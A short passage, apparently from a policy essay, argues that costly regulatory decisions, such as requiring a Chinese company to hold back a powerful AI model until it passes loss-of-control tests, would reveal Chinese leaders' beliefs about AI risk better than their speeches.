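If the sceptics are right, the argument from rapid change is much weaker for officials. Leaders who changed only their words might be as calm in private as they were in 2018, perhaps for cultural reasons. Their calm would not be evidence for the cultural explanation, though, because a wish to catch up with the United States could explain it equally well. A decision that could set Chinese companies back would be better evidence of what leaders believe than another speech. For example, the government could make a Chinese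 company hold back a powerful model until it passed tests for loss of control, even if an American rival released one first.
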